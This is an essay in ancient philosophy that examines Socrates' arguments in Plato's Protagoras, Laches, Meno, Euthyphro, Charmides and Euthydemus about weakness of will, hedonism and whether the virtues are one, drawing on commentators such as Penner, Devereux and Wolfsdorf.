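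The replacement itself is also a problem, because two names for one thing are not always interchangeable when we describe what someone believes or wants. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. Similarly, a man may reach for a cake because it is sweet without thinking about whether it is good.

Socrates can reply that the many, unlike Oedipus, have been told about the identity and have accepted it. This helps, but they accepted that things are good or bad according to the pleasure and pain they bring in the end. On that view, the pleasure of eating the cake is *a* good, while *the* good is the most pleasant life overall. Vlastos saw that a person can, without contradiction, choose something bad on the whole for the sake of a particular good it brings. Taylor answers that Socrates makes no such distinction, and Wolfsdorf supports him by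 showing that Socrates switches freely between "pleasure" and "pleasures". This is a fair point about how Plato wrote the passage, but the many can still make the distinction themselves.

### The art of measurement

The many might protest that a pleasure now is very different from a pain later. Socrates replies that they differ only in the amount of pleasure and pain, so a competent person would weigh near and distant pleasures and pains on the same scales (356a–c). He then uses the protest to give his own explanation of why people choose badly.

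Objects look larger and sounds seem louder from nearby than from a distance. If our welfare depended on choosing large objects and avoiding small ones, we would be much safer with a ruler than with our eyes, which would make us keep changing our minds and regretting our choices (356c–e). Since the many think that welfare depends on pleasure and pain, they need an art of measuring these. Someone who lacks it mistakes a small pleasure for a large one because it is near. "Being overcome by pleasure" is therefore a kind of ignorance (357c–e). Socrates postpones the question of what exactly this art is (357b).

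An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose that wine at a party would give a man 6 units of pleasure, and that the hangover the next day would give him 10 units of pain. Suppose also that the apparent size of anything is its real size divided by one plus its distance in days. (Plato gives no formula, so this rule is invented too.)

| How he judges | Pleasure | Pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
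| By appearance, the day before the party | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 | about −0.3 |
| By appearance, at the party | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | +1 |
| By measurement, on either day | 6 | 10 | −4 |

The day before a party, a man decides not to drink. At the party, the pleasure of drinking is close and looks greater than the pain of the still-distant hangover, so he changes his mind. The next morning he feels the full pain and regrets drinking. On this account, he never acts against his judgement at the time, because at the party he thinks drinking is better. If he had the art of measurement, he would multiply the apparent 5 units of pain by 2 to correct for its distance, see that the resulting 10 outweigh the 6 units of pleasure, and stay sober.

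This describes one common kind of mistake well, and it explains why people reverse their decisions as a temptation gets closer. But it relies on several assumptions.

The first assumption is that distance in time makes no difference to value. Someone might estimate the hangover correctly but care less about tomorrow. Socrates would call this an error, but his only argument is that pleasure and pain are the only things to compare. Distant pains are also often less certain, so a proper art of measurement would have to include probability. If the man has only an even chance of a hangover, the expected pain is 5, and drinking is the better choice.

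Everything must also be measurable on one scale. This is easy with invented units, but it is much harder to say how much wine would outweigh an insult to the host.

Finally, measurement has to change what the man does as well as what he calculates. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to astronomers who know that it isn't. Socrates says that the art of measurement would make such appearances ineffective (356d). But if the wine still looks better after the man has done the calculation, something has to ensure that he acts on the result.

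### The view of motivation behind the argument

The argument relies on the assumption that all desire aims at the good. *Hedonism and the Divided Soul in Plato's Protagoras* (Moss, 2014) argues that Socrates introduces hedonism to support this assumption. If pleasure and the good were separate goals, the desire for pleasure could overwhelm the desire for the good. Hedonism rules this out by treating them as the same goal. *The Unity of Motivation in Plato's Protagoras and Republic* (Thaler, 2017) describes a similar view, common among scholars, that the Socrates of the *Protagoras* recognizes no desires independent of the good and that Plato later criticizes this position by dividing the soul in the *Republic*.

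However, having a single goal doesn't rule out weakness of will. A smoker may want only the most pleasant life possible, know that cigarettes will make his life less pleasant, and light one anyway because a small pleasure close at hand attracts him more than he thinks it should. Socrates has to add that the strength of a desire always matches how good the person thinks its object is. This would make weakness of will impossible, but the many would have no reason to grant it, since they think they have seen counterexamples in their own lives.

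Socrates' argument also covers only one of the forces on his original list. Wolfsdorf thinks that it generalizes easily, since being overcome by fear can consist in overestimating future pain. Anger is harder to explain this way, because a man who kicks a locked door in anger usually isn't mistaken about how pleasant it will be.

### Knowledge or belief

At 352c Socrates claims only that nobody acts against *knowledge*, but by the end he also rules out acting against belief. If the pleasant is good, he says, nobody who "has knowledge or thought" of a better available action will do something worse (358b–c, in Lamb's translation of Plato). He adds that nobody willingly pursues what he *thinks* is bad (358c–d).

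The stronger claim, that nobody ever acts against any belief about what is best, makes it harder to see what is special about knowledge. People would act on what they know only because they also believe it, and they would act on a mistaken opinion just as reliably. Terry Penner tries to avoid this problem by looking at a stretch of time instead of a single moment. On his reading, people never act against what they believe *at that moment*, but mere beliefs tend to waver when the situation looks different, and knowledge does not. The man at the party had a true belief the day before and lost it, whereas someone with the art of measurement would have kept it.

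Wolfsdorf objects that the distinction between stable knowledge and less stable true belief comes from the *Meno* and plays no significant role in the *Protagoras*, where Socrates defines ignorance as having a false opinion about important matters (358c). According to Wolfsdorf, people who know and people who are ignorant both do what they believe to be best, but those who know are right, and so succeed in doing what is best for themselves.

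Wolfsdorf is right about the definition, but Penner's reading has some support at 356d–e, where Socrates contrasts the way appearances make us change our minds with the calm of a soul that abides by the truth. The two points are compatible because what people do at any moment depends on what they believe then, so what they do over a whole evening depends on whether they can keep believing it.

Socrates therefore has to say that people who claim they knew at the time that they were doing wrong are mistaken about their own minds, perhaps because they confuse what they thought then with what they thought earlier or think now. This seems right in some cases, but it's harder to accept when someone says "I really shouldn't" while pouring another drink. Socrates could say that such a person is only repeating words, but then he needs a way to tell real knowledge from repetition that doesn't depend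 on whether the person stops drinking.

### Courage as wisdom about what to fear

With the sophists' agreement, Socrates defines fear as the expectation of something bad (358d) and returns to courage:

1. Nobody willingly goes towards what he thinks is bad, so nobody willingly goes towards what he fears (358e, 359d).
2. The brave and the cowardly both go towards what they feel confident about (359d–e).
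3. The brave are willing to go to war, and the cowardly are not (359e).
4. Going to war is honourable, and therefore good, and therefore pleasant (359e–360a).
5. Cowards do not knowingly refuse what is better and more pleasant, so they refuse out of ignorance (360a–c).
6. What makes cowards cowardly is cowardice, so cowardice is ignorance of what is and is not to be feared (360c).
7. Courage is the opposite of cowardice, and wisdom about these things is the opposite of ignorance about them (360d).
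8. So courage is wisdom about what is and is not to be feared (360d).

Protagoras nods more and more reluctantly and stops answering at the last step. When Socrates presses him, he concedes that, given what they have agreed, nobody can be both very ignorant and very brave (360e).

This argument answers Protagoras' earlier objection that courage comes from the constitution and nurture of the soul, not from knowledge. If knowledge of what is best is always enough to make people act on it, a person who has it does not need toughness as well. Toughness without knowledge would be useless in any case, since the tough man would stand firm in the wrong places.

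The conclusion is also stronger than in the first argument. Socrates no longer says merely that brave people have some kind of knowledge. He says what courage *is*, and the knowledge in question concerns good and bad rather than diving. (In the *Laches*, he raises difficulties for almost the same definition.)

Step 4 is hard to accept if the good is pleasure. A soldier who dies in the front line does not enjoy the safety or wealth that his city gains. A coward who stays at home may have measured his own pleasures and pains accurately. Socrates would have to show either that a life saved by cowardice is so painful that death is preferable, or that other people's pleasures count in the soldier's calculation, but he does neither.

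Steps 6 to 8 again rely on the rule that each thing has only one opposite, and rashness is again a problem for it. Socrates has just said that rash and mad people feel base confidence out of ignorance (360b). They underestimate dangers, whereas cowards overestimate them. If ignorance of what is to be feared simply is cowardice, then a man who charges an army alone is a coward. If cowardice is only one form of such ignorance, Socrates needs another way to get from step 6 to step 8. The most natural is that the brave avoid both mistakes because they judge danger correctly. This makes wisdom necessary for courage and, given that nobody acts against knowledge, sufficient too, but it does not show that the two are one thing.

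### Whether Socrates is a hedonist

Scholars have long disagreed about whether Socrates accepts the hedonism in this argument or borrows it from others. Wilburn (2016), in *Plato’s Protagoras the Hedonist*, lists Grote, Hackforth, Dodds, Irwin and Taylor among those who attribute hedonism to Socrates or Plato, and Dyson, Santas, Klosko and Zeyl among those who attribute it to the many, to Protagoras, or to both. Vlastos appears on both sides, with works published thirteen years apart.

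One reason to think Socrates is sincere about hedonism is that he proposes it himself, while Protagoras resists it and the many are not present. Addressing the absent many at 354a, Socrates says that things like disease and poverty are bad only because they lead to pain and loss of pleasure, and adds, in Lamb's translation, "as Protagoras and I assert". He may mean only that he and Protagoras expect the many to give this answer. At 358a–b, however, he asks the sophists in his own voice to agree that the pleasant is good, and he later relies on their agreement. Dodds thought that nothing in the dialogue hints that Socrates assumes hedonism merely for the sake of argument.

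The case against reading Socrates as a hedonist relies heavily on other dialogues. He attacks hedonism in the *Gorgias*, and in the *Crito* he decides to stay in prison and die because escaping would be unjust, without adding up any pleasures. Zeyl (1980), in *Socrates and Hedonism*, concludes that the evidence heavily favours the anti-hedonist reading, which creates fewer problems than its rival. According to Wolfsdorf, most commentators now agree. The form of Socrates' conversation with the many also suggests that he is borrowing a premise. He asks them what *they* mean by "good", offers them the chance to take back their answer, and tells them that if they laugh at his conclusion they will be laughing at themselves (357d).

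Those who think Socrates borrows hedonism from the many have to explain why he would choose it as a premise. Shaw (2015) argues that Plato places hedonism at the centre of a group of popular mistakes, including the beliefs that wisdom is weak, that injustice can be prudent and that courage means persevering through fear. On this reading, Socrates shows the many that their own view of the good undermines their view of knowledge.

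Wilburn thinks that Protagoras is the main target. Sophists have to please their audiences, and in the *Republic* (493a–d) Socrates compares them to someone who studies the moods of a large animal and calls whatever it enjoys "good". Wilburn adds that Protagoras' speech about oil and dung mentions only bodily goods, although Socrates had warned Hippocrates about his soul. He admits that nothing in the dialogue logically commits Protagoras to hedonism, and his evidence comes mostly from characterization. Still, his reading explains why Protagoras joins the other sophists in accepting what he had earlier refused to accept. Socrates has just told everyone that weakness is ignorance, that sophists claim to cure ignorance, and that people should therefore send them their children and their money (357e). After that endorsement, it would have been hard for Protagoras to object to the claims about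 pleasure.

The evidence suggests, though not decisively, that Socrates adopts hedonism only for the sake of argument. If he really holds it, the *Protagoras* is a very odd exception among Plato's dialogues, and the passages that make him seem sincere are also what we would expect if he were leading his opponents on.

If Socrates merely borrows hedonism as a premise, he has refuted the popular explanation only for people who think that pleasure is the sole good. Anyone who values honour or justice for its own sake can refuse to replace "pleasure" with "good", and can then say without absurdity that pleasure overcame him. Socrates' alternative explanation doesn't depend on hedonism, as Wolfsdorf notes, since near goods of any kind may look larger than distant ones.

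The final argument about courage also works without any claim about pleasure, since it is enough that cowards refuse what is *better*. It does need the principle that nobody willingly chooses what he thinks is worse. Socrates attributes this principle to all wise men when he discusses Simonides' poem (345d–e), but he does not argue for it there. His argument for it at 358b–d starts from the premise that the pleasant is good.

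## Virtue and its parts in the other dialogues

In the *Protagoras*, Protagoras claims that virtue has parts, and Socrates attacks the claim. In several other short dialogues, Socrates talks about parts of virtue himself. In the *Laches* he even refutes almost the same definition of courage that he gets Protagoras to accept. But these dialogues also contain some of his best arguments that nothing in a person's character is good without wisdom.

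### Justice as one virtue among others

In the *Meno*, a visitor from Thessaly called Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates answers that he doesn't even know what virtue is. Meno replies that a man's virtue is to manage the city's affairs, a woman's is to manage the house, and children, old men and slaves have others (71e–72a). Socrates says that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. He points out that bees differ in size and beauty but not in being bees, and asks what all these virtues have in common.

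When Meno says that justice is virtue, Socrates asks, "Virtue, Meno, or a virtue?" (73e, trans. Lamb, Perseus). He explains that roundness is *a* figure, not simply figure, because there are other figures. Meno agrees and lists courage, temperance, wisdom and loftiness of mind as further virtues (74a).

This comparison differs from those with the face and the lump of gold. Round and straight differ in kind, unlike pieces of gold, but each is fully a figure, whereas an ear is not a face. The comparison also fits badly with the idea that whoever has one virtue has them all, since nothing round is straight. Socrates is only explaining what sort of definition he wants, so this may be reading too much into the comparison. Still, if he thinks that "justice" and "virtue" name the same thing, it is odd that he corrects Meno, whose first answer would have been right.

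Meno later suggests that virtue is the ability to procure good things such as gold and silver. When he agrees with Socrates that it matters how one gets them, Socrates concludes that getting them counts as virtue only if it comes with justice, temperance, piety "or some other part of virtue" (78d–e, in Lamb's translation on Perseus). He then complains that Meno has broken virtue into small change by explaining it through one of its parts, because nobody can know a part of virtue without knowing virtue itself (79a–c).

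Terence Irwin suggested that Socrates lets Meno talk of parts of virtue only to refute him. Devereux replies that Socrates brings in the parts himself and shows no reservations about them. The text supports Devereux here, although the refutation would work just as well if only Meno believed in the parts.

### Piety as a part of justice

In the *Euthyphro*, after rejecting the proposal that the pious is what all the gods love, Socrates suggests that everything pious is just, but perhaps not everything just is pious. Piety may be a part of justice, as the odd numbers are a part of number (12a–d). If so, some just acts are not pious, and piety and justice cannot be identical. In the *Protagoras* he had called them the same or extremely alike.

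Euthyphro now has to say which part of justice piety is. This is easy for even numbers, which are the numbers divisible by two. Euthyphro answers that piety is the part of justice concerned with attention to the gods, and that the rest concerns human beings (12e). Socrates says he needs only one small point explained, the meaning of "attention".

People who attend to horses or dogs make them better, but Euthyphro does not think pious people improve the gods. He therefore compares piety to the service slaves give their masters. Socrates points out that a doctor's servants help to produce health and a shipbuilder's help to produce ships, and asks what the gods produce with our help. Euthyphro says only that they produce many fine things. He then describes piety as knowing how to pray and sacrifice. Socrates calls this a kind of barter and asks what the gods get out of it. Euthyphro answers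 that they get honour and gratitude, which are dear to them. This brings the two men back to the definition they had rejected (15b–c).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scholars conclude that piety and justice are not essentially different, while others think Socrates has a specific duty to the gods in mind. The failure to distinguish the two could also be Euthyphro's. When he avoids the question about what the gods produce, Socrates tells him, in Fowler's translation on Perseus, that he turned aside when he was "close upon it" (14c), which suggests that Socrates believes the question has an answer. But even a good answer might not separate piety from justice. If the gods' work is to make people good, for example, serving them would include treating people justly.

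### Wisdom as the only thing that always benefits us

Later in the *Meno*, the two men return to whether virtue is teachable. Socrates borrows a method from geometry, which is to ask what would have to be true for the answer to be yes. In Plato's *Meno* the condition is that virtue is a kind of knowledge (87b–c), and Socrates argues that it is:

1. Virtue is good, and everything good is beneficial (87d–e).
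2. Health, strength, beauty and wealth benefit us if we use them rightly and harm us if we don't (87e–88a).
3. The same goes for any quality of the soul that is not knowledge. Boldness without sense, for example, harms the bold person (88b).
4. Whatever the soul undertakes or endures leads to happiness under the guidance of wisdom, and to the opposite under the guidance of folly (88c).
5. So no quality of the soul other than wisdom is beneficial in itself (88c–d).
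6. So virtue, which is beneficial, is "either wholly or partly wisdom" (89a, in Lamb's translation of Plato).

The argument makes a good case that we need wisdom to benefit from anything else, but it does not show that wisdom is all we need. A drug helps only in the right dose, but knowing the dose doesn't help a patient who doesn't have the drug. Similarly, boldness might contribute something to courage that wisdom can't supply, even if it is dangerous without wisdom. The phrase "wholly or partly" leaves this possibility open. Socrates is also careful in step 3 to ask only about qualities that Meno thinks are not knowledge. He speaks of courage "if it is courage apart from prudence" (88b, in Lamb's translation on Perseus), so he does not say that real courage is ever separate from prudence.

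Socrates then casts doubt on his own conclusion. If virtue were knowledge, there would be teachers of it, but he and Meno cannot find any (89d–96c). He also realizes that they have overlooked true opinion, which guides action as well as knowledge does for as long as a person holds it. A man who knows the road to Larisa, a city in Thessaly, can guide others there, and so can a man who has never been there but has a true opinion about the road (97a–b).

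Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions also tend to escape until a person ties them down by working out the reasons for them, which turns them into knowledge (97d–98a). Socrates nevertheless concludes that right opinion is "no whit inferior to knowledge" for the purposes of action (98c, Lamb's translation on Perseus). He suggests that statesmen like Themistocles governed their cities by good opinion and understood what they were doing no better than soothsayers do (99b–c).

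This is a problem for the claim that virtue is knowledge, and perhaps a worse one for the unity of the virtues. A person can acquire true opinions one at a time, but cannot acquire knowledge that way if it means mastery of a whole subject. A soldier may correctly believe that his city is worth dying for and have entirely wrong opinions about other people's property. If true opinion is enough for virtue, he could be the brave but unjust man whom Protagoras described.

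### What the knowledge would be about

In the *Charmides*, Charmides' guardian Critias proposes that temperance is self-knowledge, which he explains as knowledge of itself, of every other kind of knowledge, and of the lack of knowledge (164d–166e). Temperate people would know what they know and what they don't, and could judge other people's knowledge too. Socrates attacks this proposal, even though it sounds a lot like the awareness of his own ignorance that he claims in the *Apology*, his defence speech at his trial.

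Socrates first doubts that such knowledge is possible. No kind of sight sees itself and other sights but no colours, and anything greater than itself would also have to be smaller than itself (167c–168c). He admits he can't settle the matter and asks instead what use this knowledge would be.

A doctor recognizes health by knowing medicine, and a builder recognizes a sound house by knowing building. Someone who has only the knowledge of knowledge can tell *that* a man knows something, but not *what* he knows (170a–d). One needs medicine to distinguish a real doctor from a quack, because one has to examine them on health and disease (170e–171c).

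Socrates then imagines that the knowledge of knowledge works after all. In what he calls his dream, no false doctor, pilot or general goes undetected. People are healthier and safer at sea, and they have better shoes, but he still can't see that they would be happy (173a–d). Critias finds it hard to think what else they could need, so Socrates asks him which kind of knowledge makes people happy. Critias rejects draughts and arithmetic, says the knowledge of health comes closer, and finally answers that it is the knowledge of good and evil (174b).

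In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates says that without the knowledge of good and evil, medicine would still cure people and pilots would still prevent deaths at sea, but we could not have any of these things "well and beneficially done" (174c–d, in Lamb's translation). The Athenian expedition that sailed for Sicily in 415 BCE is an example. Its pilots got the fleet there safely, but the Athenians could not have learned from navigation whether to go, and the expedition ended in the destruction of the army.

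Critias replies that the knowledge of knowledge would benefit us because it would govern the knowledge of good along with all the others. Socrates answers that benefit comes from the knowledge of good, just as health comes from medicine (174d–175a). This is a little unfair to Critias, since an inspector who keeps unqualified doctors out of a hospital helps patients somewhat without treating them.

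Socrates remains sure that temperance is a great good (175e). If only the knowledge of good and bad reliably benefits us, the obvious conclusion is that temperance is, or at least includes, that knowledge. But nobody in the dialogue draws it, and Socrates blames the failure to define temperance on his own poor searching.

The *Euthydemus* raises a difficulty about the content of this knowledge. Socrates tells his friend Crito that he and a boy named Cleinias were looking for the knowledge that makes people happy. Knowing how to turn rocks into gold would be worthless without knowing how to use gold, he says, and the same applies to all other knowledge of how to make things (288e–289a). They therefore needed a kind of knowledge that includes both making and using. Socrates compares their unsuccessful search to children chasing larks (291b).

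They thought they had found it in the art of ruling, which puts all the other arts to use. But this art must produce something good, and they had already agreed that nothing is good except some kind of knowledge. So its value can't lie in making citizens rich or free, and it must instead make them wise and good (292b–c). Crito agrees that it does not teach them shoemaking or carpentry. In Lamb's translation on the Perseids website, it is to confer "no other knowledge but itself" (292d). People who have this art can therefore make others good, and those others can do the same in turn, but Socrates can't say what any of them are good *at* (292d–e).

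The trouble comes from combining two claims:

- Wisdom is knowledge of the good.
- The only good is wisdom.

If wisdom is knowledge of the good, and wisdom is the only good, then wisdom is knowledge of wisdom, which is knowledge of the knowledge of the good, and so on. Socrates can stop the regress only if something other than knowledge is good. In the *Protagoras*, that other good is pleasure, because the art of measurement measures pleasure and pain. If Socrates adopted that view only for the sake of argument, he still has to explain what the wise person knows.

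### Courage as wise endurance

Plato's *Laches* is about courage alone. Two fathers ask the generals Laches and Nicias whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. Socrates says the real question is how the boys can acquire virtue, and that the advisers must therefore know what virtue is. Since virtue as a whole may be too much for them, he suggests starting with a part of it, and chooses courage because people expect lessons in fighting to produce it (190b–d). He tells Meno the reverse, that nobody can know a part of virtue without knowing the whole.

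Rudebusch (2017), in *The Unity of Virtue, Ambiguity, and Socrates' Higher Purpose*, doubts that Socrates is speaking for himself here. Socrates hedges the suggestion with "perhaps" and "as seems likely", and his Greek connectives suggest that he is drawing out what Laches thinks. A few lines earlier, Socrates says that he and Laches know what virtue is, which he denies in the *Apology*. This is a good reason not to take every "we" in the passage literally. But the two hedges concern how much work the inquiry will take, and Socrates goes on to ask which of the parts of virtue they should choose, as if it were settled that virtue has parts.

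In the *Laches*, Socrates wants a definition that also covers courage away from the battlefield, and he counts as brave those who fight well against pain, desires and pleasures (191d–e). Resisting pleasure would normally count as temperance, so the two virtues already overlap before anyone has defined courage.

Laches proposes that courage is a kind of endurance of the soul (192b–c). But courage is always noble, and foolish endurance is harmful, so he has to say that courage is *wise* endurance. Socrates asks what this endurance is wise about. Someone who keeps spending money because he knows he will make a profit is not brave, and neither is a doctor who firmly refuses to give a sick patient a drink. Socrates then describes a soldier who holds out because he knows reinforcements are coming and he has the stronger position. Laches thinks an enemy who holds out against this soldier is braver,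 though more foolish, and that people who dive into wells without training are braver than experts (193a–c). It seems to follow that foolish endurance is courage, which contradicts what he has just said.

Protagoras calls untrained divers mad, while Laches admires them, but both assume that anyone who takes a risk without technical skill is a fool. Devereux, following several earlier scholars, thinks this assumption is Laches' mistake. The outnumbered soldier may know exactly how poor his chances are and still judge, correctly, that his city is worth the risk. Socrates never says it was a mistake to mention endurance. He even proposes that they show some endurance in their search, in case endurance turns out to be courage after all (194a).

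### Nicias' definition and its refutation

Nicias says he has often heard Socrates claim that people are good at whatever they are wise about. Nicias infers that brave people, if they are good, must be wise, and he defines courage as the knowledge of what to dread and what to dare, in war or anywhere else (194d–195a).

Laches objects that doctors know the dangers of illness and farmers the dangers of farming, but this does not make them brave. Nicias answers that a doctor knows whether a patient will recover, but not whether recovery is better for the patient than death (195c–d). Likewise, he says, a seer may foresee defeat or loss of property, but can't say which it is better to suffer (195e–196a). Socrates points out that lions and boars can't be brave on this view, since they lack such difficult knowledge. Nicias accepts this and calls them merely fearless (196e–197b).

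If courage is a single body of knowledge about what to fear, someone who has it in battle should also have it elsewhere. Nicias himself may not meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as enormously brave in battle but afraid to tell the Athenians how much danger their army in Sicily was in.

Socrates refutes the definition as follows:

1. Courage is a part of virtue, and temperance and justice are other parts (198a).
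2. Courage is the knowledge of what to dread and what to dare (Nicias' definition).
3. Fear is the expectation of evil, so what we should dread is future evils, and what we may safely dare is future things that are good or at least not evil (198b–c).
4. So courage is knowledge of future goods and evils (199b).
5. A single knowledge covers its subject in the past, present and future, as medicine, farming and generalship do (198d–199a).
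6. So courage is knowledge of all goods and evils, whatever their date (199b–c).
7. Someone with this knowledge would lack neither temperance nor justice nor piety (199d–e).
8. So courage is the whole of virtue (199e).

The last step contradicts the first. Socrates concludes that they have failed to discover what courage is. To avoid the contradiction, one has to give up at least one of the claims that produce it:

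| Claim to give up | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Courage is only a part of virtue | Courage is the whole of virtue, and similar arguments may show the same of justice and the others |
| Courage is knowledge of what to dread and dare | Courage is something else, or requires something more, such as endurance |
| Fear concerns only the future | Courage also covers present and perhaps past evils |
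| One knowledge covers past, present and future | Courage can be a separate expertise about future goods and evils |
| Whoever knows good and bad has every virtue | Someone can know what is best and still be intemperate or unjust |
| Whatever guarantees every virtue is the whole of virtue | Knowledge of good and bad can bring all the virtues with it without being all of them |

Giving up the claim about fear would not help Nicias much. Socrates' list of brave people does include those who bear pain well, and pain is often already present. But if courage concerns present evils as well as future ones, the argument reaches step 6 even sooner.

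The claim that there is no separate knowledge of future evils is also stronger than it looks. Someone who understands why exile will be bad for him next year also understands why it was bad for someone else last year. A historian may know a great deal about past wars and still be hopeless at predicting the next one, but prediction is the seer's job. Nicias' brave man needs to know whether an event would be bad, not whether it will happen.

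The other claims are easier to dispute. The claim that whoever knows good and bad has every virtue assumes that nobody acts against such knowledge, and Socrates does not argue for that here. Nicias says only that there is "something in what you say" (199e, in Lamb's translation on Perseus). The further step, that this knowledge is "the whole of virtue", is also doubtful, because knowledge might guarantee temperance and justice without containing them. Similarly, anyone who has a grandchild has, or once had, a child, but the child is not part of the grandchild.

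If these steps hold, however, and courage is knowledge of good and bad, then it is the whole of virtue and not a part. In the *Protagoras* (360d), Socrates defines courage as wisdom about what is and is not to be feared, but in the *Laches* (198a) he lists it among the parts of virtue. He cannot be right about both unless "courage" or "part" changes its meaning.

Devereux argues that in the *Laches*, at least, Socrates holds that virtue has parts. He could have ended by telling Nicias to give up either the definition or the claim that courage is a part, much as he offers Protagoras a choice between two claims at 333a. Instead he treats only the definition as having failed. Socrates also says that he himself calls temperance and justice parts of virtue. Rudebusch thinks that even here Socrates is only following up Nicias' answers, since he has just announced that he wants to find out what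 Nicias means by courage (197e).

Devereux also notices that the list of parts at 198a leaves out wisdom, and he suggests that Socrates regards wisdom as the whole of which the other virtues are parts. The omission is weak evidence, because Socrates adds "and other similar qualities" to the list. But it fits the end of the argument, where Socrates calls the knowledge of good and evil the whole of virtue.

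## The reading that all the virtues are identical

Nicias' definition failed because it made courage the whole of virtue, when he and Socrates had agreed that it was only a part. Some readers think the two men should have kept the definition and given up that premise. These readers hold that courage is the whole of virtue, and so are justice, piety, temperance and wisdom, because all five names refer to one state of the soul, the knowledge of good and bad.

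Rudebusch traces this reading to the German scholar Susemihl in 1855, but Devereux credits its first rigorous defence to Terry Penner's paper *The Unity of Virtue* (1973). In 1992 Devereux called the reading the standard view. Woodruff's *Socrates on the Parts of Virtue* (1976) quotes Penner's thesis that when Socrates said that virtue is one, "he meant it quite literally".

### What a general would want to know

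Before Penner, most scholars assumed that Socrates asks "What is courage?" because he wants to know what the word means. Penner thought Socrates was asking which state of mind makes brave men brave, as a general would ask in order to produce that state in his troops. Wolfsdorf, in *ΔΥΝΑΜΙΣ in Laches* (*dynamis* is Greek for "power"), says that few scholars now defend the older view.

The *Laches* fits Penner's reading well, since it begins with two fathers who want to make their sons better. Socrates also explains the kind of answer he wants, using the example of quickness (192a–b). He defines it as the power to do a lot in a short time, whether in running, playing the lyre, talking or learning. He then asks Laches which power courage is. In the *Protagoras*, too, he asks whether each virtue has a power of its own (330a, 349b).

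The argument for identity is then short:

1. Courage is whatever state of the soul makes people act bravely, justice is whatever state makes them act justly, and so on.
2. The state that makes people act bravely is the knowledge of good and bad.
3. The state that makes people act justly, piously, temperately or wisely is also the knowledge of good and bad.
4. So all five virtues are the knowledge of good and bad, and they are identical.

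This inference is valid. If the burglar is whoever broke the window, the blackmailer is whoever wrote the letters, and Smith did both, then the burglar is the blackmailer.

Premises 2 and 3 come from Socrates' view that nobody acts against their judgement of what is best. If that is right, a soldier who holds his position and one who runs away must differ in what they think, and so must an honest man and a thief. Anyone who believes the soldier who ran may have known he should stay, but been more frightened than the one who stayed, will reject premise 2.

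A story that Socrates tells in the *Apology* (32c–d) suggests how a single body of knowledge could explain both brave and just acts, though knowing which dangers to face seems a different subject from knowing what one owes one's neighbours. The Thirty, the oligarchs who briefly ruled Athens, ordered him and four others to fetch a man named Leon from Salamis for execution. The others went, but Socrates went home. His refusal was just because the arrest was unjust, and brave because the Thirty might have killed him for it. The same judgement, that doing wrong is worse than dying, explains both the justice and the bravery of his refusal.

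Nobody can tell whether a danger is worth facing without knowing how bad the alternatives are, and these may include cheating a friend or betraying the city. So courage requires knowledge of more than warfare. This is probably the best argument that the virtues are a single form of knowledge, although it doesn't cover people who merely have correct opinions about some of their choices.

John McDowell gives a modern argument with a similar structure. A virtuous person is sensitive to what a situation requires, and this sensitivity fully explains what the person does, without any extra incentive such as a good reputation. Since a virtue is the state that accounts for virtuous acts, the sensitivity is the virtue. McDowell calls this a preliminary case and applies it first to particular virtues, each with its own specialized sensitivity, before turning to virtue in general.

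Both arguments work only if knowledge completely explains virtuous action. If people act on their knowledge of what to do only when they are also steady under pressure, then steadiness is part of the explanation, and is plausibly part of courage too.

Wolfsdorf objects that Penner confuses what Socrates asks with why he asks it. A doctor may ask what malaria is because she wants to cure it, but she is still asking about malaria, not cures. According to Wolfsdorf, Socrates is asking for a real definition, which states what courage is. This objection is fair, but it only slightly weakens the identity reading. Wolfsdorf agrees that Socrates assumes in the *Laches* that courage is a power that produces brave acts. On that assumption, defining courage requires identifying the power.

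### Two names for one state

Before Hippocrates, Greeks spoke of an illness called the Sacred Disease, and some thought a god or spirit had taken hold of the patient. Penner, in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'*, supposes that this illness was epilepsy, a disorder of the brain. "The Sacred Disease" and "epilepsy" differ in meaning, and a person could understand both names without realizing they refer to the same illness. Parents who sent for help when their child had a seizure wanted it for whatever was really wrong, even if their theory of the illness was mistaken.

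Penner uses the example to discuss justice in the *Republic*, but it applies equally to the five virtues. Protagoras thinks of brave people as eager to go where others are afraid to, and of justice as something cities can't exist without. He is right that these are different ideas, but it doesn't follow that they are ideas of different states.

The identity reading does not imply that every just act is brave, because one state of the soul can produce different kinds of act. The same state can lead someone to repay a loan and to defend a bridge in battle, just as influenza causes both fevers and coughs.

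However, the example shows only that the virtues *could* be identical. Medical research can also find several causes behind one name, as when doctors found that several different viruses cause hepatitis. Penner's general might discover that different qualities make some soldiers good at charging and others good at enduring sieges. "Courage" would then name two states, which would increase the number of virtues.

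Another question is what the single state would be. Penner thinks that for the historical Socrates, justice was expertise in getting the greatest good available to oneself in the circumstances. Many people would call this a useful skill but say that justice is about how we treat others. David Sachs made a similar complaint about the *Republic* in 1963, accusing Plato of changing the subject from ordinary justice to psychological health. Penner replies that Thrasymachus, who argues in the *Republic* that successful injustice pays, means to talk about whatever justice really is, just as the parents meant whatever illness their child really had.

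Penner admits that this reply is not enough by itself, and that Plato owes his readers some initial reason to believe that justice could be so unlike what they expected. With the Sacred Disease, both sides could at least point to the same seizures. Socrates would have to show that his expert in self-interest pays debts and keeps promises, even when nobody is watching.

### The evidence for identity in the *Protagoras*

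When Socrates returns to his opening question at 349b, he asks whether the five names apply to one thing or each to a separate thing. He immediately adds that Protagoras had chosen separate things. Devereux, like Irwin before him, infers that Socrates is offering the same choice as at 329d. Most scholars think that Socrates accepts the first option at 349b. If so, he accepts the view Protagoras rejected at the start, that there is one thing with several names.

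Socrates also states most of his conclusions about the virtues themselves, not about the people who have them. He concludes that temperance and wisdom are one thing (333b), that wisdom is courage (350c), and that courage is wisdom about what is and is not to be feared (360d). At the end he says he has been trying to show that justice, temperance and courage are all knowledge (361b). He could have concluded only that brave people are always wise, which would have been enough to refute Protagoras. Some of his arguments for these conclusions are bad, but they are still evidence that he was trying to show that the virtues are identical.

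The exception is his hedged conclusion about justice and piety, which gives defenders of identity less than they would like.

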